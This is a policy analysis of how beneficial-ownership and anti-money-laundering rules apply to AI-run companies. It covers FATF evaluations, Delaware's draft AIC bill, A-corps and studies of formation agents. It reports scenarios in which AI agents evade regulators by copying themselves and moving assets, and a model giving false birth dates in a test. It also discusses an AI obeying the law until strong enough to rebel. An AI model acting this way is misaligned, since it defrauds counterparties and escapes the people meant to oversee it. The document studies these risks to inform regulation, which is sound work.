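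The report criticises the Treasury's exemptions from ownership reporting. FinCEN's reporting system does not cover American companies or US persons who own foreign ones, and FinCEN does not check the information it receives. FATF estimates that about 11,667 foreign companies a year will have to report, compared with the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover. An annual figure and a total are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter. The report also found that the United States had not shown that such a narrow duty was proportionate to the risks.

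American authorities often manage without a register of beneficial owners. According to the assessors, they can identify these owners in complex investigations, using the powers and skills that earned the country its good grades elsewhere. But they lack quick access to the information and a systematic way to find suspect companies. An investigator with a court order could probably establish that nobody was behind a particular AI-run company, but would first need a reason to look.

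Much of this repeats FATF's previous evaluation, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), which found "serious gaps" in access to ownership information and gave ownership transparency the same low grade it has now. According to Pasquali, in *US States Enable Money Launderers, Undermine Federal Investigators*, FATF also found in 2016 that state governments generally did not collect accurate ownership information. The 2026 report found that they still generally do not.

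The law improved for a while. In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies. In 2024, after the Corporate Transparency Act took effect, it raised the rating by two levels to largely compliant. JD Supra lists weaknesses that remained. Some states had no list of a company's directors, and no state expressly prohibited nominee directors. The 2026 report lowered the rating to partially compliant and gave the same rating on Recommendation 25, which covers trusts and similar arrangements.

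The United States made no such improvement on gatekeepers. In 2016 it was rated non-compliant on Recommendations 22, 23 and 28, which cover gatekeepers' duties and supervision. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) still listed these as the country's three non-compliant ratings. Congress has passed no law since then bringing lawyers, accountants or formation agents under the standard.

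FATF has placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two ways of monitoring a country after an evaluation. The United States is not on FATF's separate grey list. FATF also set priority actions for the country to complete within three years. These include giving federal authorities timely access to accurate information about the owners of American companies, and removing the exemption for US persons, which the Treasury made permanent in August.

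The Treasury has shown little sign of changing course. In early November, before the report was public, it announced the evaluation under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system. The headline fairly describes most of the grades, but not the two on gatekeepers and company ownership. The states' lawsuit could restore ownership reports sooner than the follow-up does, but only Congress is likely to bring lawyers, accountants and formation agents fully within the Bank Secrecy Act.

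## Whether a named human behind the company is enough

If the United States did everything FATF asks of it, its formation agents would have to look for the beneficial owner of each company they formed. They would usually find a human behind an AI-run company, but that person might not make any of its decisions.

### Running the ownership search

Suppose the furniture importer hands her company to an AI agent. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and pays the suppliers, and she stops following what it does. A formation agent then takes the company on as a client and starts FATF's three steps. The first step, the search for owners, still finds the importer and her brother, so the formation agent records them both and stops after that step.

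The later steps work little better. If the importer had sold the company to its thirty employees, each with a stake too small to count, the second step would be to look for a human who controls the company by other means. The AI agent controls it but is not a human, so the formation agent would record the managing director, who may do no more than sign what the AI agent drafts.

A formation agent that asked more questions could get further with the second step. Someone, perhaps the contractor who installed the AI agent, can probably change its instructions or switch it off, and that person arguably controls the company by other means. FATF's three steps do not mention this kind of control, and the formation agent would have to know about the AI agent before it could ask who has it.

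The finished file contains names, dates of birth, addresses and shareholdings. An investigator could use these to find the importer, who could probably stop the AI agent or explain who set it up. But the file does not show that an AI agent makes the decisions, who operates it, or whether anyone can stop it.

A search for the human behind a company finds no one only if the company's papers name no human, and a single nominal director is enough to prevent that. The search therefore works best against AI-run companies that make no effort to look ordinary.

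Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much it matters to have a named human behind the company. Some think it is enough for a human or a parent company to have to answer for what the AI agent does. Others expect that human to be a figurehead. Others would give AI agents a legal form of their own, so courts could deal with them more directly.

### A responsible owner: Delaware's draft

Company law accepts that many shareholders have little idea what their company's managers do, as long as there is someone to sue or prosecute. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how the law currently traces whatever an AI system does to a legal person, and a company's responsibilities ultimately to identifiable humans. Its example is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as separate from the airline. California has gone further by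 barring people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, a rule in force since January 2026, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*.

On this view, the importer's inattention is no excuse. She chose the AI agent and takes the profits, so she should bear the risk.

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, may base a new type of company on this idea. A draft bill from June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), managed by an AI agent. AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised 30-month trial in which the state could exempt participants from some of its rules.

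Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. The company-law half of the draft allows the member to be a human or a Delaware company, but the sandbox half admits only legal entities organised in Delaware. During the trial, therefore, the importer could not own an AIC directly and would have to form an ordinary Delaware company to own it.

The member would have to name a human as its point of contact with the state and disclose any criminal convictions of its key personnel. It would also designate a human representative to act for it. The draft does not expressly require anyone to name the humans who own the member, though the committee running the sandbox could ask.

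The draft relies more on capital requirements than on named people. An AIC would have to hold assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by Delaware's Secretary of State, with at least that minimum in cash or something close to it. If the minimum were $50,000, a furniture AIC that owed $200,000 would need more than $250,000 in assets, including $50,000 in cash or something close to it. It would also need enough capital for its line of business and the ability to pay its debts on time. The member would have to top up the capital whenever it fell short, and the AIC's creditors could enforce that duty.

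In return, the member would not otherwise be liable for the AIC's debts, with some exceptions. The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

The duty to top up the capital seems to conflict with this protection. The AIC's liabilities include contingent ones, such as a claim a court has yet to decide. If the AIC's heaters burned down a customer's warehouse, its member might have to cover the whole loss, which limited liability normally prevents. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the aim was to protect owners from automatic liability, as in any limited liability company. A later version may settle the conflict. Either way, the top-up duty is useful only to the extent that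 the member can pay. The member would have to prove it had enough capital when it applied, but the draft does not clearly require the member to keep that capital.

The rules on audit and shutdown are stricter than anything in ordinary company law:

- The AI agent must document every action it takes.
- The member must keep the records, including the AI agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial and produce them for audit on request.
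- The member must swear that it is technically able to terminate the AI agent.
- The sandbox's administrator can suspend the trial and order the AIC dissolved, without going to court first, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, deceptive trading or business outside the approved purpose.

An AIC that lost its member, for example through bankruptcy, would have to wind up its business. This would prevent one kind of company with no human behind it, one that keeps trading after its owner has gone.

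The draft also gives registered agents a small part in this system. An AIC's registered agent would need to serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs and have a staffed office in Delaware. It would hold contact details for the member's human representative and instructions for reaching the AI agent, and would have to follow any rules the Secretary of State made on verifying identities. A court could bar agents who broke the rules. But the draft does not require registered agents to find out who ultimately owns the AIC, monitor its business or report suspicions.

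The simplest provision may be the most useful to gatekeepers. An AIC would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, and its founding certificate would have to state that an AI agent manages it. A bank or formation agent could then learn from the first document it saw that an AI runs the company, which an ordinary ownership search doesn't show.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that having no supervised option for AI-run companies in the United States would be worse. They point out that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from running a company today, and they expect a ban to fail. They predict that without a supervised option, the activity would move offshore, "beyond the reach of any court".

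Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay both have a stake in the plan, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the sandbox's committee. Nay runs Norm Ai, the compliance software company that leads the project with the state. Patibanda-Sanchez also told a June meeting that a new type of company would greatly benefit the state's revenues, about a third of which already come from company taxes and fees.

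Their argument is persuasive for businesses willing to accept supervision. But the draft's conditions on capital, records and shutdown do not apply to ordinary Delaware companies, so an owner with something to hide would have little reason to choose an AIC. By December 2026 the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee, and a subcommittee member had said the full legislature would not consider it until 2027.

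### The human as a figurehead

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, was much less optimistic about keeping a responsible human involved. The article concerns companies in which software makes every decision and humans can no longer modify that software. Such a company could hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court, so outsiders might not be able to tell it from any other company. A gatekeeper could verify that all these people were real and their documents genuine without meeting anyone in charge.

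LoPucki identified four weaknesses in company law that would help AI-run companies. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and a company can quickly move from one country's rules to another's. Governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. Governments also compete to sell charters, so one that asks difficult questions risks losing business to others.

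Later events have supported the last point. Company fees and taxes made up over a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, and the share has since grown. LoPucki also reported that a federal law on ownership reporting had little chance of passing. Congress later passed one, the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury's exemption for American companies has put the country roughly back where it was in 2018.

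Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2018 LoPucki thought running a complex business might take a supercomputer costing $500,000 to $1 million. The AI agent in the Stockholm café costs about as much per day as the café takes in on a slow day.

LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because software can't be arrested and doesn't fear punishment. This assumes the AI agent is willing to break the law. In Andon Labs' December test, one model gave false birth dates and another refused to. Whether LoPucki's prediction holds therefore depends partly on which model runs the company and who instructed it.

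In a December 2026 paper, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, develop the point about punishment. Markovic reports that they call AI-run companies machine corporations, or M-corps, and argue that an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. If breaking a rule would earn $1 million and carried a one in five chance of a $3 million fine, the expected fine would be $600,000, so a company run only for profit would break the rule. A human director would also have to consider a one in five chance of prison.

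Copying makes this problem worse. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows companies governed by software, and doing business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the regulator in court and moves assets to sister companies, including new ones it forms. The regulator might win every case and still achieve little. The scenario is hypothetical, and the AI agents that lost money on fifteen online shops in December are far from able to carry it out. But forming companies and filing documents are already among the tasks AI agents do best.

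Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle to prove intent. A company's guilt usually depends on what its employees intended, but evidence of an M-corp's intent might lie in millions of documents of AI reasoning, some of it unreadable to humans. The Delaware bill would partly address this by presuming that an AI agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. A court could then hold an AIC responsible without reading its logs, at least in disputes under that law.

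Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have a known person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They also want a national register that records which person supervises each AI agent, and they would prohibit AI systems from reasoning in a form that humans can't follow. If an opaque AI agent caused harm, more of the liability would fall on its developer. They suggest that FATF could revise its standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

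They admit they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The second gap is serious because a paid stand-in is the kind of figurehead their main remedy is supposed to rule out.

### Bayern's company without human members

Some legal scholars think software can already run a company without a human figurehead. Bayern (2014) argued that American law allows a limited liability company (LLC) to exist with no members, and that such a company would be a useful legal form for software that runs itself.

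An LLC's members can set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement, which can require the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The software can then use the LLC's legal rights, though it has none of its own. Bayern's example was a vending machine business whose software paid people to install and stock the machines. Andon Labs set up something similar years later.

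The difficulty is the founder, who is still a member. Bayern argued that under New York's statute and a model law for the states, the founder could simply leave and the LLC would survive. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that an LLC without members could exist only briefly under either law, and LoPucki also found Bayern's reading questionable. But Bayern had described another version that does not depend on it:

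1. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put software in control.
2. The founder makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. The founder withdraws from both.

Each LLC's only member is now the other LLC, so the rules for companies without members never apply. LoPucki accepted that this would work under both laws.

Other critics expected courts to block the result because it was too far from anything the law had dealt with, because judges would fear robots taking over, or because law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019) rejected these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. In a summary on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) added that requiring human members would change little, because an LLC could have thousands of them and an operating agreement that lets them act only unanimously, so in practice they would never act. Bayern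 is probably right about the wording of the statutes, but a judge with real victims in court might be less willing to follow that wording to its conclusion.

Even if company law allows the two LLCs, the FATF standard deals with them fairly well. A gatekeeper looking for the owner of A finds B, and the owner of B is A. It finds no human owner or controller, and if no human holds a management post either, it cannot complete its checks. In a country that applies the standard, A and B should struggle to find a lawyer or a bank. The LLC with thousands of powerless members is the harder case. None of them owns 25 percent, so the gatekeeper records a senior manager, and the file looks much like that of any widely held company. (Delaware's draft would rule out both arrangements for AICs, because an AIC must have exactly one member and that member cannot be another AIC.)

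### A-corps: making the AI itself answerable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, also want AI agents to act through companies, but with disclosed human owners. They point out that an AI agent can copy itself, hand work to other models and shut the copies down within minutes, so after an accident it may be unclear which AI acted and for whom. They propose a new type of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. The owners would have to disclose who they are, and any sale would take effect only once a public register had recorded it.

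An A-corp would act through digital keys. Suppose the importer owns an A-corp and gives its master key to her main AI agent. That agent can give a helper a token valid only for purchases of up to $100. When the helper orders a lamp, the supplier's software checks the token against the public register and accepts the order. If the helper tries to order a $5,000 sofa, the check fails. Every action carries a signature, so an investigator can trace it through the main agent to the A-corp and then to the importer.

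The named human might still be a figurehead, and the proposal allows for this. Arbel and colleagues think that no owner can follow everything AI agents do, so punishing the owner will often deter nothing. They would instead penalize the AI-run company, or A-corp, by taking its property. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and it has less of both if it causes harm and a court takes the A-corp's assets. It therefore has a reason to obey the law and to share the A-corp's keys only with AI agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that share keys carelessly can be expected to lose their assets and fail. This deterrent requires only that an AI agent act to further its goals, not that it feel fear or regret.

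The argument is plausible but untested. It works only if a court can reach the AI agent's resources, and in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario those resources move to a sister company as soon as a regulator appears. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage the formation of large numbers of them, but that cost would have to be much higher than today's fee for an ordinary LLC.

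They also consider an AI agent that behaves well only until it is strong enough to rebel. They reply that a lawful way to build wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help defend the legal order they profit from. But an AI agent could build wealth lawfully in order to become strong enough to rebel, so this reply does not fully answer the worry.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps by choice. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never chose to deal with it, a dishonest AI agent can lie about its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant transactions, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials, much as banks check customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm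 the agent caused.

For a formation agent, an A-corp's credential would serve the same purpose as the letters "AIC" in a company's name. But humans acting for themselves would need no credential, so an AI agent that pretended to be the importer would avoid the check. The system therefore depends on businesses being able to tell when they are dealing with AI.

### Argentina's bill and the American bans

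Argentina has proposed putting more of the risk on humans than Delaware would. Its president, Javier Milei, set out the idea of "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. But the government's bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. A human could therefore lose everything they own, whereas in Delaware the owner's other property would mostly be safe.

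Unlimited liability gives an honest promoter a strong reason to supervise the AI agent. But it is much less of a threat to someone who owns nothing, and a dishonest founder would look for such a person. Milei has conceded that letting AI systems use their own judgement in unpredictable settings "entails real risks". *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (O'Connell, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who found it unclear what sanctions could restrain an AI chief executive. In December, Markovic still described the plan as a proposal.

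By contrast, Markovic reports that at least four American states prohibit AI personhood. The idea behind these bans is popular. In a June 2026 poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?*, 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, while 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

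The bans probably do little about AI-run companies. They stop a court from treating an AI system as a legal person, but an AI-run company does not need its software to be one, because the company itself is the legal person and the software decides what the company does. A state that wanted to keep humans in charge would have to regulate who may manage a company, which is closer to what Hoel and Aguirre propose.

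| Proposal | Human it requires | Who bears the loss | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's AIC | A point of contact and a representative; the owner is a company during the trial | The AIC, plus its owner's duty to top up the capital | Draft, expected before the legislature in 2027 |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | A legal representative and a promoter | The promoter, without limit | Proposed |
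| A-corp | Disclosed owners | The A-corp, and its owners in cases such as fraud | Academic proposal |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | Someone with real control | The responsible human, and developers of opaque AI agents | Academic proposal |

### Control, punishment and the lenient jurisdiction

All four proposals name a human, so they differ mainly in what they require that human to do. Hoel and Aguirre's rule requires the most, and it works only if someone can verify real control. An auditor could verify part of this by asking the importer to stop the AI agent and seeing whether it stops, and Delaware's records would show how often she had overruled it. But the test would cover only the copy the auditor was shown, and other copies could be running elsewhere. The test also wouldn't show whether she understood the decisions she approved. The EU defines control as the possibility of imposing decisions,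 which is easier to check than judgement, so a gatekeeper could reasonably start there.

Punishing figureheads is also difficult, because one who knew nothing has often committed no crime. Money laundering, for example, generally requires knowledge. Lawmakers could punish figureheads anyway, but this might deter careful people and leave the job to those with little to lose. They could also hold responsible whoever directs the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that under Australian law, a company's officers include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its finances. That might include whoever writes the AI agent's instructions.

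If a company has no named human behind it, the state can still close it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments already have an off switch for AI-run companies, because they can dissolve the companies they create. Dissolution should work well against a single company with a warehouse and a bank account, but much less well against a group that can replace a dissolved company within days.

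The power to dissolve a company stays with the government that created it. If the Marshall Islands chartered an AI-run company, Delaware could not dissolve it. Bayern and LoPucki stress that other jurisdictions generally let a company operate under the internal rules of the place that formed it, so one permissive government may be enough to let AI-run companies operate elsewhere. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use this fact to argue against bans, while Hoel and Aguirre use it to argue for international rules.

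Even with a lenient charter, a company still has to rent a warehouse, open a bank account and hire a lawyer where it does business, and those places can set their own conditions. FATF's customer checks apply to foreign companies as well as local ones. If FATF required gatekeepers to find a human who could stop the AI agent, a company from the Marshall Islands would have to produce one before a French bank or notary could accept it. An American formation agent could still take the company on without asking, because the United States has not applied even the existing standard to that profession.

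## Whether a professional would notice

A duty to find the human behind a company does little good if professionals don't ask who that person is or can't recognise an AI-run client. Researchers and campaigners have tested whether professionals ask by posing as suspicious clients, and many professionals offered to help without finding out who the client was. There is far less evidence on whether a professional could tell that an AI agent was giving the instructions. A formation agent could require a certified passport from every customer and still not know that software was writing a customer's emails.

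### Shopping for an anonymous company

In about 2010, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman began asking firms for companies that nobody could trace to their owners, the kind FATF's rules are meant to prevent. In *Global Shell Games*, they describe sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The firms, which they found through web searches, ranged from law practices to specialist formation agents.

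The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company in order to reduce their tax, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential. Most asked which identity documents the firm would need. Some versions of the email added a warning sign, a reminder of the rules or an offer of extra money. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so differences in the replies should come from the emails and not from the firms. The researchers did not go on to buy a company from any of the firms.

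Forty-eight percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport or similar document. Some of these firms would have accepted an ordinary scan, but 22 percent of all replies asked for no identification at all. Most emails got no reply, so these offers of an untraceable company amounted to about 9 percent of the emails sent.

Most of the firms that didn't reply probably had reasons unrelated to risk. The researchers wrote to them again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers, and over 90 percent ignored that email too. The researchers checked this because a firm that doesn't reply may be quietly turning away a suspicious stranger, in which case the rules would be working better than these figures suggest.

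Firms in tax havens were better at asking for identification than firms in rich countries. On average, a customer would have had to contact about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the separate American sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and only ten replies asked for a certified document.

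This is probably because tax havens had been under international pressure to regulate these firms, while some of the countries applying the pressure had not regulated their own. Australia, whose reform was still years away, also did badly. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) later compared the results with a database of each jurisdiction's laws. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more careful firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. Regulation seems to help, but a country's laws are a poor guide to what its formation agents do.

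### What warning signs changed

FATF expects gatekeepers to check riskier clients more closely. To test whether they do, the researchers made some of the consultants look like obvious risks. The table gives the results for the international sample as percentages of all emails sent.

| Who the sender claimed to be | Firm replied | Offered a company with no identification | Asked for certified identification |
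| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A consultant from a low-risk country such as Norway | 55% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| A government procurement consultant from a country with high corruption | 46% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| A consultant to Muslim charities from a country associated with terrorism | 42% | 5.4% | 15.3% |

The warning signs made firms less likely to reply, but those that replied to the procurement consultant were no more careful than those that replied to the Norwegian. Both clients were about as likely to receive an offer without identification. The terrorism profile reduced such offers by more than a third, but firms asked that client for certified documents less often than they asked the harmless one.

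Mentioning FATF's rules made little difference, so ignorance of them was probably not the main problem. Mentioning their own tax authority had more effect on American firms, cutting offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. When a client offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent.

These firms had only made offers by email, and some might have asked for a passport once the customer placed an order. But the researchers had asked directly what documents each firm needed, and followed up if the reply did not say. The consultants were all fictitious, so the firms that wanted no identification were offering companies to people who did not exist, based on a few emails. This was years before an AI agent could have written those emails.

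### A decade later

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, and refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two rounds used different lists of firms, and Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the small differences. It is safer to conclude that ten years of new rules brought no visible improvement.

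Several countries had spent those years building registers of beneficial owners. The test measured only whether firms asked for documents, so it could not detect any benefit from the registers. But the registers did not require documents either, and the UK's included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

The same team then extended its test to banks, forming 12 real companies and asking around 5,000 banks and 7,000 formation firms to open accounts for them, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some companies came from places that should have worried a bank, such as Pakistan or the British Virgin Islands, and others from Australia or New Zealand. The risk made almost no difference to whether banks were willing to open an account, and formation firms reacted to it even less.

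About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say it had to be the owner's, so a passport from whoever sent the email might have been enough. In an AI-run company, the sender could be an employee who has never met the owner, or a nominee who knows nothing about the business.

Banks were no keener on a company with a turnover of $30 million than on one with $500,000, so greed does not explain these results well. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in *Banking bad?* that banks handle each application in a standard way without weighing up the particular client. A good routine is useful because a firm that asks everyone for a certified passport will also ask clients who seem harmless. But a firm that relies on a checklist is badly placed to act on something odd that isn't on it, and many checklists are unlikely to cover an AI agent's involvement.

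One experiment did find a large change in behaviour. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, wrote to law firms, accountants and formation agents under the names of six Russian officials whom several governments had placed under sanctions. A web search would have revealed this at once. Yet in 2019 and 2020, in countries with the relevant sanctions laws, 4.2 percent of these emails led to an offer without proper identification of the owner, against 4.1 percent for ordinary names. (Only 236 of the emails in this comparison used a sanctioned name, so it could have missed a small effect.)

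The researchers tried again in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The sanctions laws they were testing had not changed, but firms had become far less likely to reply to the sanctioned names. The drop was largest in countries that had such laws, so the laws probably mattered once people were alert. Professionals might likewise give AI-run clients little attention until the first big scandal involving one, then start looking for them soon after.

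### Meeting the client in person

A client might seem easier to judge in person than by email. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, tested this in New York. Its investigator posed as an adviser to an African minister of mines who had collected millions of dollars from companies seeking mining rights. The minister supposedly wanted to buy a house, and perhaps a jet and a yacht, without his name appearing. According to CBS News, the investigator phoned 50 law firms and got meetings with 16 lawyers at 13 of them.

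Global Witness' *Lowering the Bar* (2016) reports that lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms suggested using anonymous companies or trusts to hide who owned the minister's property. One lawyer ended the meeting after hearing the story, and another firm declined later by email. Fifteen of the 16 lawyers offered advice, according to ABA Journal's *Group goes undercover at 13 law firms*.

The test was less damning than these numbers suggest. All of the meetings were preliminary, and no firm took the investigator on as a client. Most of the lawyers asked something about the source of the money, and those who made suggestions said they would need to do further checks first. One of the lawyers, the American Bar Association's president at the time, said he would need more facts and that a crime would be a problem. Global Witness placed him in a different category from the other lawyers it named. But most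 of the 16 did not clearly say they would refuse to help with something illegal. At least two of the lawyers later received a public censure, according to General Counsel News' *Another N.Y. Lawyer Censured After 60 Minutes Sting Report*.

The investigator spoke of "grey money" or "black money" and told two of the lawyers outright that it came from bribes. The lawyers could hardly have missed these warning signs, but most kept talking to him. American law did not require them to check or report him, and European lawyers might have behaved differently. Meeting a client therefore gives professionals a chance to notice something suspicious, but they also need a reason to act on it.

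An AI-run company would probably give a lawyer much less to notice. If it sent a polite employee to discuss a warehouse lease, the meeting might involve nothing suspicious. The employee would be real, the business might be legal, and questions about where the money came from, which unsettle a corrupt minister's adviser, could have honest answers.

### Formation agents in 2026

Much company formation now involves no meeting. HMRC's *Company formation and sale of off-the-shelf firms*, part of the UK tax authority's manual for inspectors, describes formation agents that typically work through online platforms, with software that can submit applications directly to the register. Many depend on low prices and high sales. Some form more than 1,000 companies or partnerships a month, or nearly 50 every working day, so spending ten minutes on each would take up one employee's whole day.

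These firms have better tools than they had in 2010. HMRC accepts that electronic identity checks can reduce the risk of impersonation, but warns that they do not stop a "clean skin", a person with no criminal record, from setting up companies for a gang. An AI-run company fronted by a cooperative human presents the same difficulty. HMRC advises formation agents to question why the customer wants the company and whether the explanation is credible. This is good advice, but hard to follow 50 times a day. HMRC's guidance on these visits does not mention AI agents.

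Since 30 June 2026, the UK's anti-money-laundering rules have also covered the sale of "off-the-shelf" companies, which a firm registers in advance to sell later.

A professional can miss even an obvious warning. Tax Policy Associates' *Who's behind the fake banks on Companies House?* (2025) found that one man had repeatedly registered companies under the names of real banks, and that a legitimate formation agent had formed one of them for him. The report reproduces the February 2023 certificate of a company called UBS Group AG Ltd. An agent needs no expertise in financial crime to wonder why a large Swiss bank is using a high-volume online service. Probably nobody read the name, or whoever did had no time to think about it. An AI-run furniture company with an ordinary name would be much harder to spot.

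### Recognising an AI's instructions

A formation agent contacted by email has only a few lines to judge, usually a proposed company name, some details about the shareholders and a question about the price. Human customers write such messages from templates, through translation software or with an AI assistant, so it is hard to tell from the style who made the decision. Findley and colleagues could make an invented Swede more convincing by adding a couple of grammatical mistakes, so even clumsy English is weak evidence of a human author.

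A phone or video call used to be a stronger check. FATF's *Horizon Scan*, a 2025 paper on AI and deepfakes, warns that anyone with a smartphone can now produce a convincing deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a person's face or voice, within minutes. It adds that telling real recordings from false ones takes advanced technical expertise, and that detection methods can quickly become obsolete. In one case it describes, criminals imitated a company's senior executives on a video conference and told its finance chief to transfer $25 million. A formation agent meeting a new client by video has less to go on than the finance chief, who presumably already knew how the executives looked and sounded.

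FATF recommends "liveness" checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera, and several independent ways of confirming identity. These also help against forged identity documents, which AI has made easier to produce. But they test for impersonation, so, like an electronic identity, they would not expose the importer who has handed her company to an AI agent.

The paper also covers AI agents. FATF is concerned that criminals could use them to run whole laundering schemes with little human oversight, moving money through hundreds of accounts and inventing the paperwork to match. In one scenario, a specialist at a formation firm uses an AI system to find weakly regulated countries. In all four of the paper's worked scenarios, the AI agent is a tool and a human criminal benefits from the scheme. FATF does not discuss a company whose AI agent answers to nobody, and its warning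 signs are not designed to detect one.

Several of those warning signs concern payments, such as deposits that leave an account as soon as they arrive. Others concern devices, such as an internet address that does not match the customer's profile or a device shared by several apparently unrelated customers. Banks are well placed to see both kinds. A formation agent might see the device but, as HMRC notes, usually cannot see the company's bank account.

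### The arithmetic of a rare client

Even a formation agent that recognised AI-written messages perfectly would learn little about whether a client was run by AI, because AI-run clients are presumably rare and ordinary clients also use AI to write.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 new client in 10,000 is AI-run, that all AI-run clients send AI-written instructions, and that 40 percent of ordinary clients do too. Among a million new clients, 100 are AI-run and 999,900 are ordinary. All 100 AI-run clients and 399,960 of the ordinary ones send AI-written instructions. If a formation agent flags a client for sending them, the chance that the client is AI-run is 100 in 400,060, or about 1 in 4,000.

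A second sign might appear in 90 percent of AI-run clients and 5 percent of ordinary ones, whether or not they write with AI. Checking for it too would leave 90 AI-run clients and about 20,000 ordinary ones, so the chance that a remaining client is AI-run would rise to about 1 in 220. The table continues the calculation with further signs that are equally good and independent of the others.

| What the agent has seen | AI-run clients | Ordinary clients | Chance that the client is AI-run |
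| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI-written messages | 100 | 399,960 | 1 in 4,000 |
| One further sign | 90 | 19,998 | 1 in 220 |
| Two further signs | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Three further signs | 73 | 50 | 3 in 5 |

The value of a sign depends on how much more common it is among AI-run clients than among ordinary ones. AI writing is only 2.5 times as common among AI-run clients, and that ratio will fall as more people write with AI. If 80 percent of ordinary clients did so, AI writing would raise the chance that a client is AI-run to only about 1 in 8,000. The further signs are each 18 times as common, so any one of them is much stronger evidence than AI writing, even if AI writing could be detected perfectly.

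A 1 in 220 chance that a flagged client is AI-run may be good enough for a large firm. An agent that forms 12,000 companies a year would find AI writing and one further sign in about 240 of its clients, or 20 a month. If a closer look takes half an hour, the agent would spend ten hours a month to find roughly one AI-run company a year. A small law firm with 100 new clients a year would flag about two of them and could wait a century for its first AI-run client. Its lawyers would reasonably start ignoring these signs. The case for screening is therefore much stronger for the big online agents, which also see more AI-run clients.

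The result also depends heavily on the assumed share of new clients that are AI-run. If that share were 1 in 100, AI writing and one further sign would together raise the chance that a client is AI-run to almost 1 in 3. A firm that specialises in technology start-ups, or a state that advertises itself to AI-run companies, might reach a 1 in 100 share long before others.

### Which signs are worth having

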